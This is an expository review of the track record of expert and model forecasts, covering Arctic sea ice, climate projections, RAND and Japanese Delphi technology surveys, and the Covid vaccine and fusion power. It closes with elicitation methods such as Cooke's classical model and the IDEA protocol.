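*Predicting September sea ice* (Stroeve, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) found that, in the first six years, the median forecast was close to the outcome in 2008, 2010 and 2011 and far off in 2009, 2012 and 2013. The forecasts were close when the ice stayed near its long-term downward trend. In July 2012 the median forecast was 4.6 million square kilometres (km²), but an August storm broke up the floes and the ice fell to a record low of 3.6 million km². Forecasters expected another low in 2013 and gave a median of 4.0 million km², but the summer was cool and 5.35 million km² remained.

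The outcome also fell outside most of the stated ranges, 11 of 15 in 2012 and 13 of 16 in 2013. These misses are weaker evidence against the forecasts than they seem, because the contributors used several kinds of range, including some meant to contain the outcome only half the time. The misses also come from only two summers, both chosen for their extreme outcomes.

Hamilton and Stroeve therefore compared the July medians for all eight years with three mechanical rules. The errors are in millions of km², and the root mean squared error gives large misses more weight.

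| Forecast, 2008–2015 | Root mean squared error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook median | 0.696 | 0.432 |
| Straight trend line | 0.721 | 0.503 |
| Curved (quadratic) trend line | 0.739 | 0.480 |
| Same as last year | 0.816 | 0.555 |

The Outlook beat all three, though its advantage over a straight line was only 3% on one measure and 14% on the other. *Forecast Skill of the Arctic Sea Ice Outlook 2008–2022* (2023) used a slightly harder benchmark, which extends the trend line and adds part of the ice's current deviation from it. The June median slightly beat this benchmark, but the July and August medians did not.

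Sea ice forecasts based on judgment did somewhat worse than those from models. Their typical errors were 150,000 to 170,000 km² larger than those of statistical methods and the most complete simulations. Without the public's entries, the gap narrowed to 100,000–130,000 km² and was no longer statistically significant, so experts' judgment may not be much worse than their models.

### Which way the Outlook missed

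*Arctic sea ice forecasts*, from the Met office (Britain's weather service), lists the June median forecasts and the outcomes for 2010 to 2024. Subtracting each forecast from the outcome gives an average error of +0.10 million km², with a standard error of about 0.13 million. There was more ice than forecast in seven years and less in eight. If the forecasters had underpredicted change, the average would be clearly negative.

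The two latest summers don't alter this. The median forecast in June 2025 was 4.35 million km² (Bushuk, Bhatt and colleagues, *Sea Ice Outlook Monthly Report*, 2025). The outcome was about half a million km² higher, based on the figure in the Met Office's *Arctic and Antarctic end-of-season report* (2025), adjusted for a difference between two satellite indexes. The June 2026 median was about 4.45 million km² on the Outlook's own index, as derived from the Met Office's *Briefing on Arctic and Antarctic sea ice* (2026). The ice covered 4.60 million km² on its lowest day, according to the US National Snow and Ice Data Center's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026), and the September average can't be lower than that.

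Some forecasters even predicted more ice loss than was physically plausible. In 2021 the organisers began accepting forecasts in early September. Applying the September rate of loss from each year since 1987 to the ice present on 31 August 2021 gave a range of 4.9 to 5.4 million km². Fifteen of the twenty forecasts were below that range, which implied a record rate of loss for the rest of the month. The outcome was 4.9 million km².

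The Outlook's forecasts still show strong signs of anchoring on the previous year's ice. Between 2008 and 2022, the median forecast had a correlation of 0.86 with the previous September's ice and only 0.27 with the ice in the September being forecast. The previous year's ice deserves little weight, because its correlation with the following year's is only 0.13 once the trend is removed. The pattern appears in both simulations and statistical forecasts, and nobody has explained it satisfactorily.

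The effect of this anchoring on accuracy is less clear. Applying Campbell and Sharpe's regression to the fifteen June medians gives a γ of about 0.6, which implies a weight of nearly 40% on the previous year's ice. But the standard error is 0.4, and γ becomes slightly negative if 2013 is excluded. Anchoring also can't produce much consistent bias here, because September ice has shown almost no trend since the Outlook began.

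### Projections over decades

The longer records of climate forecasts consist almost entirely of model output. A modelling team feeds assumed emissions into a simulation of the atmosphere and oceans, so scoring a forecast fairly requires checking those assumptions as well as the result.

*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten matched. Fourteen matched when the comparison was of warming for a given amount of extra trapped heat, which removes the effect of errors in the assumed emissions. James Hansen's middle scenario of 1988, for example, overstated later warming by about half, largely because it assumed higher emissions of methane and ozone-destroying gases than actually occurred.

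The oldest projections are the most relevant to discontinuous change. Global temperature had barely risen between the 1940s and the early 1970s, so a forecaster who extrapolated from those decades would have expected little warming. Climate modellers correctly predicted a lasting increase in the rate of warming because they had a physical theory linking carbon dioxide to temperature.

The models did much worse on ice, and at first on sea level.

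| Quantity | Projected by models | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of September Arctic ice, 1953–2006 | 2.5% per decade | 7.8% per decade |
| Loss of September Arctic ice, 1979–2006 | 4.3% per decade | 9.1% per decade |
| Sea-level rise, 1993–2011 | 2.0 mm a year | 3.2 mm a year |
| Sea-level rise over about 30 years from the early 1990s | About 8 cm | About 9 cm |

The ice figures come from *Arctic sea ice decline* (2007), in which Stroeve, Holland and colleagues estimated that summer ice loss was about thirty years ahead of the average model. The shorter sea-level comparison, against central projections from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), comes from Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave's *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (2012), which also found that global temperature agreed well with the projections.

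The last row is from Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues (2025), who scored the IPCC's projection from the mid-1990s in *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*. The projected total was nearly right, but partly by luck. The projection underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by about 2 cm, so the other contributions together must have been about 1 cm too high.

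Most of these errors are in the same direction, and most involve ice. Ice sheets and floes can lose mass through processes such as sliding and cracking, which the models of the time represented poorly or omitted. Because the same gap in knowledge explains errors in several rows, those errors are weaker evidence than several separate failures would be.

### The least-drama argument

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, attribute such errors to a social cause. They argue that scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, and therefore demand stronger evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one. Climate scientists also face public accusations of alarmism, which makes overstating a danger feel riskier than understating it. The paper's authors expect these pressures to push scientists toward less dramatic answers, which they call "erring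 on the side of least drama".

Their clearest example is the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected 18 to 59 cm of sea-level rise by the 2090s. The range left out any future speed-up in ice-sheet flow because the published research offered no agreed way to estimate it. The report disclosed the omission, but many readers saw only the range. An assessment that includes only what its contributors can agree on will tend to omit the upper tail in this way, even if most of them privately think it belongs there.

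Brysse and colleagues' argument that scientists err on the side of caution is plausible for written assessments. It is much harder to show that scientists do this in general, partly because the paper draws on cases already known to be underestimates. Much of the evidence is also model output, which caution could affect only indirectly, if modelers reject versions whose results look extreme. The IPCC's ranges don't show what the scientists themselves expected, so we can't tell from them whether an underestimate came from caution or from missing physics.

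The temperature record is evidence against a general tendency to underpredict change, because the models matched it. So is the Outlook, in which scientists could submit any number and, if anything, slightly overpredicted change on average.

A few prominent researchers predicted much faster ice loss. In 2007 Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School projected that Arctic summers could be ice-free by 2013, and in 2012 Peter Wadhams of Cambridge expected the final collapse in 2015 or 2016. "Ice-free" conventionally means less than 1 million km² of ice, and the actual minimum has stayed several times larger. One heuristic forecast in the 2015 Outlook, made by extending an earlier trend in extent and thickness, was 1 million km²; the outcome was 4.63 million.

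Past data could not have settled which forecasters were right. Stroeve and colleagues found that three curves fitted the observations up to 2013 well. Two steepened as they approached zero, and the third flattened. A forecaster who picked a steepening curve was, knowingly or not, making a claim about the physics of thin ice.

After 2007, the decline in September Arctic sea ice nearly stopped. Every September since then has had less ice than any September before 2007, but the Met Office puts the trend from 2007 to 2025 at only −0.02 million km² per decade. In September 2025 there was 0.81 million km² more ice than the long-term linear trend implies. The modelled decline, which looked thirty years too slow in 2007, has therefore had time to catch up with the observed one, and the size of the models' error depends heavily on the year in which it is measured.

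The pause doesn't show that the danger has passed, because the Met Office found that ice declined in every other month over the same period, including by 0.49 million km² per decade in October. Winter ice had also seemed to be stabilising, but *Record low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* (Chan et al., 2026) showed that the apparent slowdown disappeared when two more winters of data were added.

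The failed predictions of an ice-free Arctic also came from individuals, and the wider field never adopted them as its central forecast. They are evidence that dramatic forecasts can fail badly, and the consensus would have been less accurate if it had moved all the way to the boldest view. Beyond that, they are little help in judging whether the consensus was too cautious.

### The heat of 2023 and 2024

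The models have their best record on global temperature, but 2023 was much warmer than forecast. In December 2022, the Met Office forecast that 2023 would be 1.20°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, with a range of 1.08 to 1.32°C. The outcome was 1.46°C, well above the top of the range. The miss of 0.26°C is equal to about thirteen years of warming at 0.2°C a decade.

For 2024 the Met Office forecast 1.46°C, with a range of 1.34 to 1.58°C, and the outcome was 1.53°C. This forecast was much better than the one for 2023, but it was also easier, because by December 2023 the forecasters had seen that year's jump. Their new central figure was the same as the 2023 outcome.

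The yearly forecast differs from the long-range projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored. A projection for the 2020s can have the right trend even if a forecast for one year is wrong about the weather and the oceans. The miss in 2023 therefore doesn't overturn the earlier record by itself. Temperatures staying above the projected path would matter much more.

Much of the extra heat came from El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, which replaced an unusually long cool phase during 2023. *Recent global temperature surge intensified by record-low planetary albedo* (Goessling, Rackow and Jung, 2024) estimated that El Niño and the other known causes left about 0.2°C unexplained. It linked the gap to a shortage of low clouds, which meant that the Earth reflected less sunlight than in any other year of the record examined. Cleaner ship fuel may have contributed, because sulphur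 pollution brightens clouds and international rules cut it sharply in 2020. Natural variation or warming itself could also have reduced the low clouds.

*The 2023 global warming spike was driven by the El Niño–Southern Oscillation* (Raghuraman, Soden and colleagues, 2024) gives the Pacific a larger role. In climate simulations, spikes as large as the one in 2023 were rare overall but occurred about 10% of the time when an El Niño followed a long cool phase.

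The two explanations imply different corrections to the forecasts. If 2023 was a one-in-ten event, forecasters should widen their ranges for years like it and keep their central estimate. If warming is reducing cloud cover, the long-run rate of warming is probably higher than they assumed, and they should also raise the central estimate. Two hot years aren't enough data to tell which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

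### Tipping points and ice sheets

The climate forecasts that rely most purely on expert judgment concern the largest changes, and nobody can score them yet. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked 43 scientists about five possible events, including the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a major change in Atlantic Ocean circulation. Because the scientists were so unsure, they could give a range of probabilities for each event instead of one number. From the answers, Kriegler and colleagues calculated that the probability of triggering at least one of the five by 2200 was at least 16% if the world warms by 2–4°C from its 2000 level, and at least 56% if it warms by more.

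These forecasts are conditional on warming that hasn't happened, and their deadline is almost two centuries away. The events are also hard to date, because an ice sheet could pass the point of no return decades before anybody could be sure of it. A tipping point might therefore already have been triggered while the forecast still looked wrong. Even a clear outcome would be little evidence of calibration. The scientists gave all five systems up to a 44% chance of surviving warming of more than 4°C, so their survival wouldn't show that the forecasts were poor.

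Expert forecasts of ice-sheet loss can be checked against measurements, but their target dates are still distant. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 specialists how much the ice sheets would add to sea level. For a world 5°C warmer than before industrialisation, the pooled median for 2100 was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. That long upper tail is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for the least dramatic answer. When asked privately for quantiles, the specialists quantified the kind of outcomes that the 2007 assessment had left out.

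We don't know whether the tail is too long or still too short. Bamber and colleagues gave more weight to specialists who did well on test questions with known answers. A good score shows that a specialist's ranges contain the right answer about as often as they should when the facts can be checked, but it can't show that the specialist knows how fast an ice sheet would collapse.

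## Technology: expert panels and long-range predictions compared with outcomes

Expert panels have predicted dates for future inventions since the 1960s, so most of the dates in the early forecasts have passed. These forecasts resemble the AI timelines surveys more than forecasts of costs or sea ice do, because they name the year of an event. For these dates, a negative signed error means the technology arrived earlier than predicted.

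### How a Delphi panel works

Many of these panels used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed as an alternative to face-to-face debate. The experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Nobody has to contradict an eminent colleague openly, and persuasive speakers have no advantage.

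For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer recruited 82 experts, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, for six panels on subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation and space. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first round, the organisers asked the science panel which inventions the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years, and condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second, each expert spread a probability for each item over several periods, which gave the year by which that expert thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened. In the third, the organisers reported where the panel agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth, they passed on the majority's view and the minority's reasons, and asked for a date again.

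One item was the widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change people's personalities. Its median date moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2050 at first and from 1980 to 2000 by the end. Across all the repeated questions, the middle half typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Argument may explain some of this, but the organisers also reworded items between rounds, and the panel's membership changed. Gordon and Helmer conceded that they should have pressed harder for the minority's reasons.

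Feedback can move forecast dates later as well as earlier. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the second round of a Japanese survey narrowed the range of answers and moved the forecast date two or three years later for about a fifth of topics.

### What became of the 1964 forecasts

Gordon and Helmer used the panels' median dates to predict that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon and crews would have flown past Mars and Venus. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars and regional weather control would be past the experimental stage. None of these developments happened by the predicted date.

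Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 of the study's forecasts and counted 11 as correct under a strict test. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date, so a 1964 forecast for 1984 was correct only if the event came between 1978 and 1990.

The population panel, by contrast, predicted too little change. Its median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. It expected about 8 billion by 2100, a number the world reached in 2022. Gordon and Helmer noticed at the time that the panel's whole middle range lay below a simple extrapolation of past growth. The study used the same method for both topics, but its forecasts overestimated change in space travel and underestimated population growth, which was steady.

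Some of the forecasts are too vague to score. The automation panel placed "automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots" between 1990 and 2010. That forecast was correct if adaptive cruise control counts, since it was on sale before 2000, but clearly too early if the phrase means driverless cars.

Judges can also be lenient. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), an informal look back published by RAND itself, reports that many of the predictions came true and gives readily available oral contraception as an example. But the pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960, four years before the study. Judges can lose details of the original forecasts too. Mullins was puzzled by a forecast of lightweight rocket weapons for soldiers by 1984, because armies had used the bazooka since 1942. But the full list in the 1964 study describes a much stranger weapon,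 a cheap one that fires silent plastic projectiles lit by a match.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers have scored several larger collections of forecasts, with very different results. Mullins's 61 RAND forecasts belonged to a set of 435 from sixteen documents. Fye and colleagues (2013) had applied the same 30% rule to an earlier collection. Albright (2002) scored a famous list of forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reported how the forecasts in the first five surveys had turned out.

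| Review | Forecasts scored | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullins | 435 on many subjects, at least ten years ahead | Event within 30% of the time span, either side | 35% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | The same | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Average rating by eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology by 2020 | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | Average score 0.76 |
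| Yokoo | 4,320 topics from five surveys | At least partly realised by the time of the check | About 70% |

Much of the spread comes from the scoring rules. Suppose an expert predicted in 1995 that a device would appear in 2020. If it appeared in 2005, the forecast fails under the 30% rule but gets full credit from Kott and Perconti, who accepted any arrival by 2020. If it appeared in 2025, the results are reversed. Scoring every early arrival as correct can't show whether experts expect change too late, which is the error critics complain about.

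Kott and Perconti's score is generous in other ways. They removed the forecasters' caveats and accepted a system that had passed its tests, even if no army had fielded it. All ten judges were civilian employees of the US Army. However, the list also contains contradictions, which lower the score. One statement puts high-power lasers on combat aircraft, while another says that no ground or air platform will carry laser weapons, so at most one could be true. (One of the five sources was a novel.)

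The Kahn and Wiener list is more useful for judging the direction of error because the book indicates how confident they were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that they expected to agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely by 2000. They separately listed "less likely" innovations, with probabilities of up to about 83%, so they presumably thought the main list more probable than that. If so, they expected at least 83 of the 100 innovations, but about 45 occurred. The failures included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. This is strong evidence that they expected too much change, though it comes from two authors rather than a panel.

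The Japanese figure of 70% depends heavily on counting partly realised topics. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, reports full and partial realisation separately, about twenty years after each survey. The share of topics fully realised fell from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth, while the share partly realised rose from 36% to 58%. One reason may be that later surveys included more questions about fundamental science. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) checked 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys and again found about 70% at least partly realised.

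A rating of "partially realized" can mean very little. The fifth survey, published in 1992, included a forecast that cleaner energy and other human efforts would help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance by 2016. The judges marked it "partially realized" at the end of 2009, and Yokoo's article lists it among the technologies that arrived more than five years early.

### Computing compared with transport, space and energy

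The reviews agree much more closely on which subjects are easier to forecast. Albright found that about 80% of predictions about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for vehicles, weapons and armour. In Japan, a high share of information and communications topics were fully realised, while realisation rates were low for transport and energy.

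Albright's explanation is that forecasters in 1967 could already see steady exponential growth in computing power and a sustained fall in its cost. Space travel and energy had no comparable record of falling costs, and Yokoo reports that cost, as well as technical difficulty, was a major obstacle in those fields.

But the scores for computing don't show that experts got its pace right. Albright's judges and Kott and Perconti's both assessed, in effect, whether something had happened by the target year. If computing advanced faster than experts expected, more of their predictions would have come true by then, raising their scores. Experts can therefore score well in a fast-moving field while underpredicting its progress. Low scores for space and transport mostly reflect predicted developments that didn't arrive.

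For some topics in the Japanese surveys, the forecast date has kept moving later. In 1977 the panel expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. In the 1982 survey the date was 1999 or 2003, depending on which field's panel answered, and in the 1992 survey it was 2007 or 2011. In the ninth survey, about eighteen years later, it was 2023, with general clinical use expected by 2032. Each time, the forecast date was roughly fifteen to twenty years away. The date for a city-wide traffic control system also moved later, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth.

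### The Covid-19 vaccine and fusion power

The Covid-19 vaccine is the best-known recent case of a technology arriving sooner than past development times suggested. A new vaccine typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, and even the accelerated Ebola vaccine took five. A forecaster who relied on the Ebola record in early 2020 would have predicted a Covid-19 vaccine in 2025.

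Most experts' forecasts departed from that record, but by different amounts. In *10 Questions and 4 experts on Corona* (Iwasaki, Krause and colleagues, spring 2020), the vaccine scientist Rino Rappuoli thought it would be difficult to make any vaccine available in under 12 months, and Gérard Krause warned that early estimates in an epidemic tend to be too optimistic. In May, *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* surveyed more than 1,000 virus specialists, most of whom thought a vaccine likely within 18 months. The researchers called this "very optimistic". General physicians were more pessimistic. In *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19*, an international survey from 2020, 23.2% expected no useful vaccine and 43.8% expected to wait at least a year.

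Scoring these answers requires a definition of "available". *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* handled this well by asking separately about results from a large field trial, a vaccine for people at highest risk, and a vaccine for the general public. It asked for a best, soonest and latest estimate for each. Pfizer announced 90% efficacy on 9 November 2020 (*COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*). Britain and the United States began vaccinating high-risk groups in December, and all American adults were eligible by 19 April 2021.

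The first vaccinations outside trials came about seven months after the May survey. Rappuoli's minimum was too long by about four months, and two-thirds of the physicians were wrong. The virus specialists' answer was correct, though "within 18 months" doesn't show how early they expected a vaccine. Their forecast was also far better than one based on the historical record alone.

The record was misleading because it reflected more than scientific difficulty. Rappuoli attributed the usual long delay mostly to the wish to be absolutely sure that a vaccine is safe and effective, and noted that an emergency changes the balance of risks. Regulators and researchers then changed how they ran trials, and governments and companies spent heavily. Messenger RNA vaccines, which used a new technique, were also quick to design. Rappuoli knew this, but none had yet been approved, so the technique's past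 success rate offered no guidance.

Money and urgency don't always have this effect. Respondents to Japan's 1992 survey expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. In 2009 the judges listed it as unrealised, citing technical difficulty, and no company had brought one to market by 2025.

Fusion power is a clearer case of overprediction. RAND's science panel gave a median date of 1986, and three-quarters of its members thought fusion power was more likely than not by 2000. Experts in the RAND study typically put their 90% date 1.8 times as far away as their 50% date, which implies a 90% date of about 2004 for fusion. No fusion plant was supplying electricity by then, or by the end of 2025, so the signed error is at least +39 years on a 22-year forecast. The vaccine forecast was off by months, but a fair comparison should account for the difference in horizon.

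### Which way the errors lean

Mullins also measured signed errors and found that, overall, long-range forecasts were equally likely to put the date too early or too late. This is the most direct evidence that forecasters don't generally expect too little change. The finding may even understate how often forecasts were too early, because events that still haven't happened, such as lunar bases and fusion power, have no arrival date from which to calculate an error, while events that happened earlier than forecast are all counted.

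In the same study, expert opinion was the least accurate of the main methods, with 16% of forecasts correct, compared with 48% for extrapolation of quantitative trends. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study and were about breakthroughs, while half of the trend forecasts were about the growth of urban and rural populations. The gap therefore reflects the difficulty of the questions more than the ability of the experts.

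Japan's record shows errors in both directions. About twenty years after each survey, judges found that 20–30% of the topics with later forecast dates had already come about, at least in part. That share is consistent with unbiased forecasts, since an event can have up to a 50% chance of happening before any year earlier than its median date. But in the fifth survey's life science topics, 29 of the 46 dated after 2010 (63%) had come about by the end of 2009. That is more than unbiased medians should produce, so these experts were probably too cautious, unless the judges were too generous. In energy and space, only one or two topics came about early.

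Memorable cases make both kinds of error look larger than they are. Japan's sixth survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells by 2015, and scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep shortly afterwards, in February 1997. Yokoo blames the use of medians, but doesn't show that a minority of respondents had expected it sooner. The 1971 survey had predicted a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000, which was much closer to the actual date.

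In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that we can learn little about accuracy from past exercises. He cites vague wording, missing probabilities, the lack of any simple benchmark and weak incentives for accuracy, since the organisers of even the best-known studies apparently never checked their results. Without probabilities, a 45% success rate could mean overconfidence or good calibration. He also found the random-guess benchmarks used by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues unconvincing.

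A larger gap is that these reviews start from lists of things people predicted, which can't include an invention nobody thought of. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they made no attempt to count technologies that arrived unforeseen. Such lists will always make experts look more prone to overprediction than they are. This gap matters less for a survey about AI, because the event is already named and only its date is in question. The record gives no reason to move every expert median date earlier. The case for earlier dates is strongest in computing, where the scoring rules would have hidden early arrivals.

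## Ways of asking experts that reduced the error

Survey organisers choose the questions and the rule for combining the answers, and better choices might fix any of three faults in the record. Experts may project the wrong growth pattern (as in the flat solar forecasts), give ranges that are too narrow (as in the wind survey), or miss a jump. Researchers have scored some procedures against real outcomes, tested some only in the laboratory, and recommended others without testing them.

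### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Most panels weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each test question, the expert gives a median, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

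If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low values, 45% between the low values and the medians, 45% between the medians and the high values, and 5% above the high values. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* measures the departure from this pattern as

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of test questions, pᵢ is the expected share of true answers in each of the four intervals, and sᵢ is the actual share. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, and halving their width roughly doubles it. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but falls to zero if accuracy is below a cut-off.

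Here are three invented experts who answered ten test questions.

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals, lowest to highest | Accuracy | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wide ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 33% |
| B, ranges half as wide | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 2 | 67% |
| C, ranges as narrow as B's | 0, 2, 3, 5 | 0.0006 | 2 | 0.05% |

Half of the true answers were above C's high values, as happens when someone consistently expects too little growth. C therefore has almost no influence, no matter how confident C's answers sounded.

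The main evidence comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020). It covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered test questions on subjects from volcanoes to food safety. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of calibration. To check whether the differences between experts were only luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among each panel's members a thousand times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

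They then set the weights using 80% of the test questions, scored the pooled forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Weighting by performance gave a better combined score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration was slightly worse. The average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. But each split held out so few questions that only severe miscalibration would lower this score much.

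Most of the improvement in central forecasts came from a simpler change: pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result. The usual practice of averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.46 times as large. Pooling, which requires no test questions, therefore cut the error by about 32%, and the best performance weights cut the remaining error by only another 12%. Cooke and colleagues call the combined gain a 65% improvement, but the error fell by 39%.

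In an example from the magazine *Resources*, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200, but the experts' medians averaged more than 500. Combining their distributions with equal weights gave a median of 286 and a 90% range of 1 to 4,769. Weighting the experts by performance gave a median of 230 and a range of 60 to 350. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) explains that averaging single numbers does so badly because a few experts make very large errors. Adding more experts can therefore make the average worse, though a larger panel does help if its members state probabilities.

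The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts went from having all the weight to having none, depending on which three questions Cooke and colleagues held out.

The bigger difficulty for forecasting discontinuous change is that test questions need known answers, so they usually come from existing conditions. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator used test questions about past changes in food prices to weight experts who were forecasting prices after Britain left the European Union. An expert with a good sense of how much prices normally vary would earn a high weight, even without understanding what would happen when the trading rules changed.

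### Asking for the extremes first

In many protocols, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate. If people set a range by adjusting too little from their best estimate, as Tversky and Kahneman thought, this order should give wider ranges. The 2015 wind survey used this order, and costs still fell below the median expert's low scenario.

In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Mandel, Collins and colleagues tested the effect of order alone in three online experiments with 550 people. Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head, and gave their best estimate either first or last. The order made no difference to the calibration of their ranges and had a statistically significant effect on the best estimates in only one of nine comparisons. Giving the best estimate last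 may still help slightly, since the average error was then 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points smaller in all three experiments. But the participants were members of the public answering quiz-like questions, so the result may not apply to specialists forecasting in their own field.

Letting experts choose the confidence level has better support. Mandel and colleagues cite a study in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) studied a four-step question that lets experts set the level themselves. The expert gives a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best estimate, then states the chance that the truth lies between the low and high values.

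The organisers convert every range to the same confidence level so that they can compare the ranges. Suppose an expert's best estimate is 10, and the expert is 60% sure that the truth is between 6 and 20. To get an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 10 − 4 × 80/60, or about 4.7, and the upper end becomes 10 + 10 × 80/60, or about 23.3.

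Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, report that the four-step question reduces overconfidence. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is probably what helps, because the order of the steps mattered little in Mandel and colleagues' experiments. Technology forecasters are still overconfident, since *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* finds that experts' ranges for energy costs in 2030 are generally narrower than those from statistical models.

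### Discussion between two private estimates

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses the four-step question within a modified Delphi procedure. Each expert first investigates the question and answers privately. The group then sees everyone's answers without names, and a facilitator asks people to explain their reasons and sort out different readings of the question. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these estimates mathematically. The aim is to share evidence without requiring experts to agree.

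Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey boat would count at one reef later that year. Seventy-six people answered in the first round and 58 in the second. One question couldn't be scored because the agency changed how it reported turtle strandings. On the other 13, the pooled group answers almost always beat individual answers, and the second round improved both.

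Some of that improvement came from correcting mistakes. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per two-minute tow after confusing the count with the percentage of coral cover, and changed the answer to 0.6, closer to the true figure of 0.14. Another had misjudged how far south the reef was. An average of first-round answers would have included both errors undetected.

A larger test used a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2011. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues analysed 155 questions about political and economic events, nearly all of which resolved within a year. Most participants' Brier scores improved after discussion, and those who commented and shared material more had better scores. No comparison group answered twice without discussion,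 so some of the improvement may have come from considering the question a second time. The more active participants may also have scored better because they were already better informed.

Hanea and colleagues used the same tournament to test Cooke's weights outside his own collection of studies, applying them to a group of the previous year's best performers. The weights improved the group's Brier score slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant. There was probably less to gain because all the group's members were good forecasters.

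Discussion can also make ranges narrower. Participants gave narrower ranges around their probabilities in the second round, but those with narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate. The most active participants in the discussion didn't narrow their ranges more than others. Hanea and colleagues therefore suspect that seeing other people's ranges, rather than the exchange of reasons, caused the narrowing.

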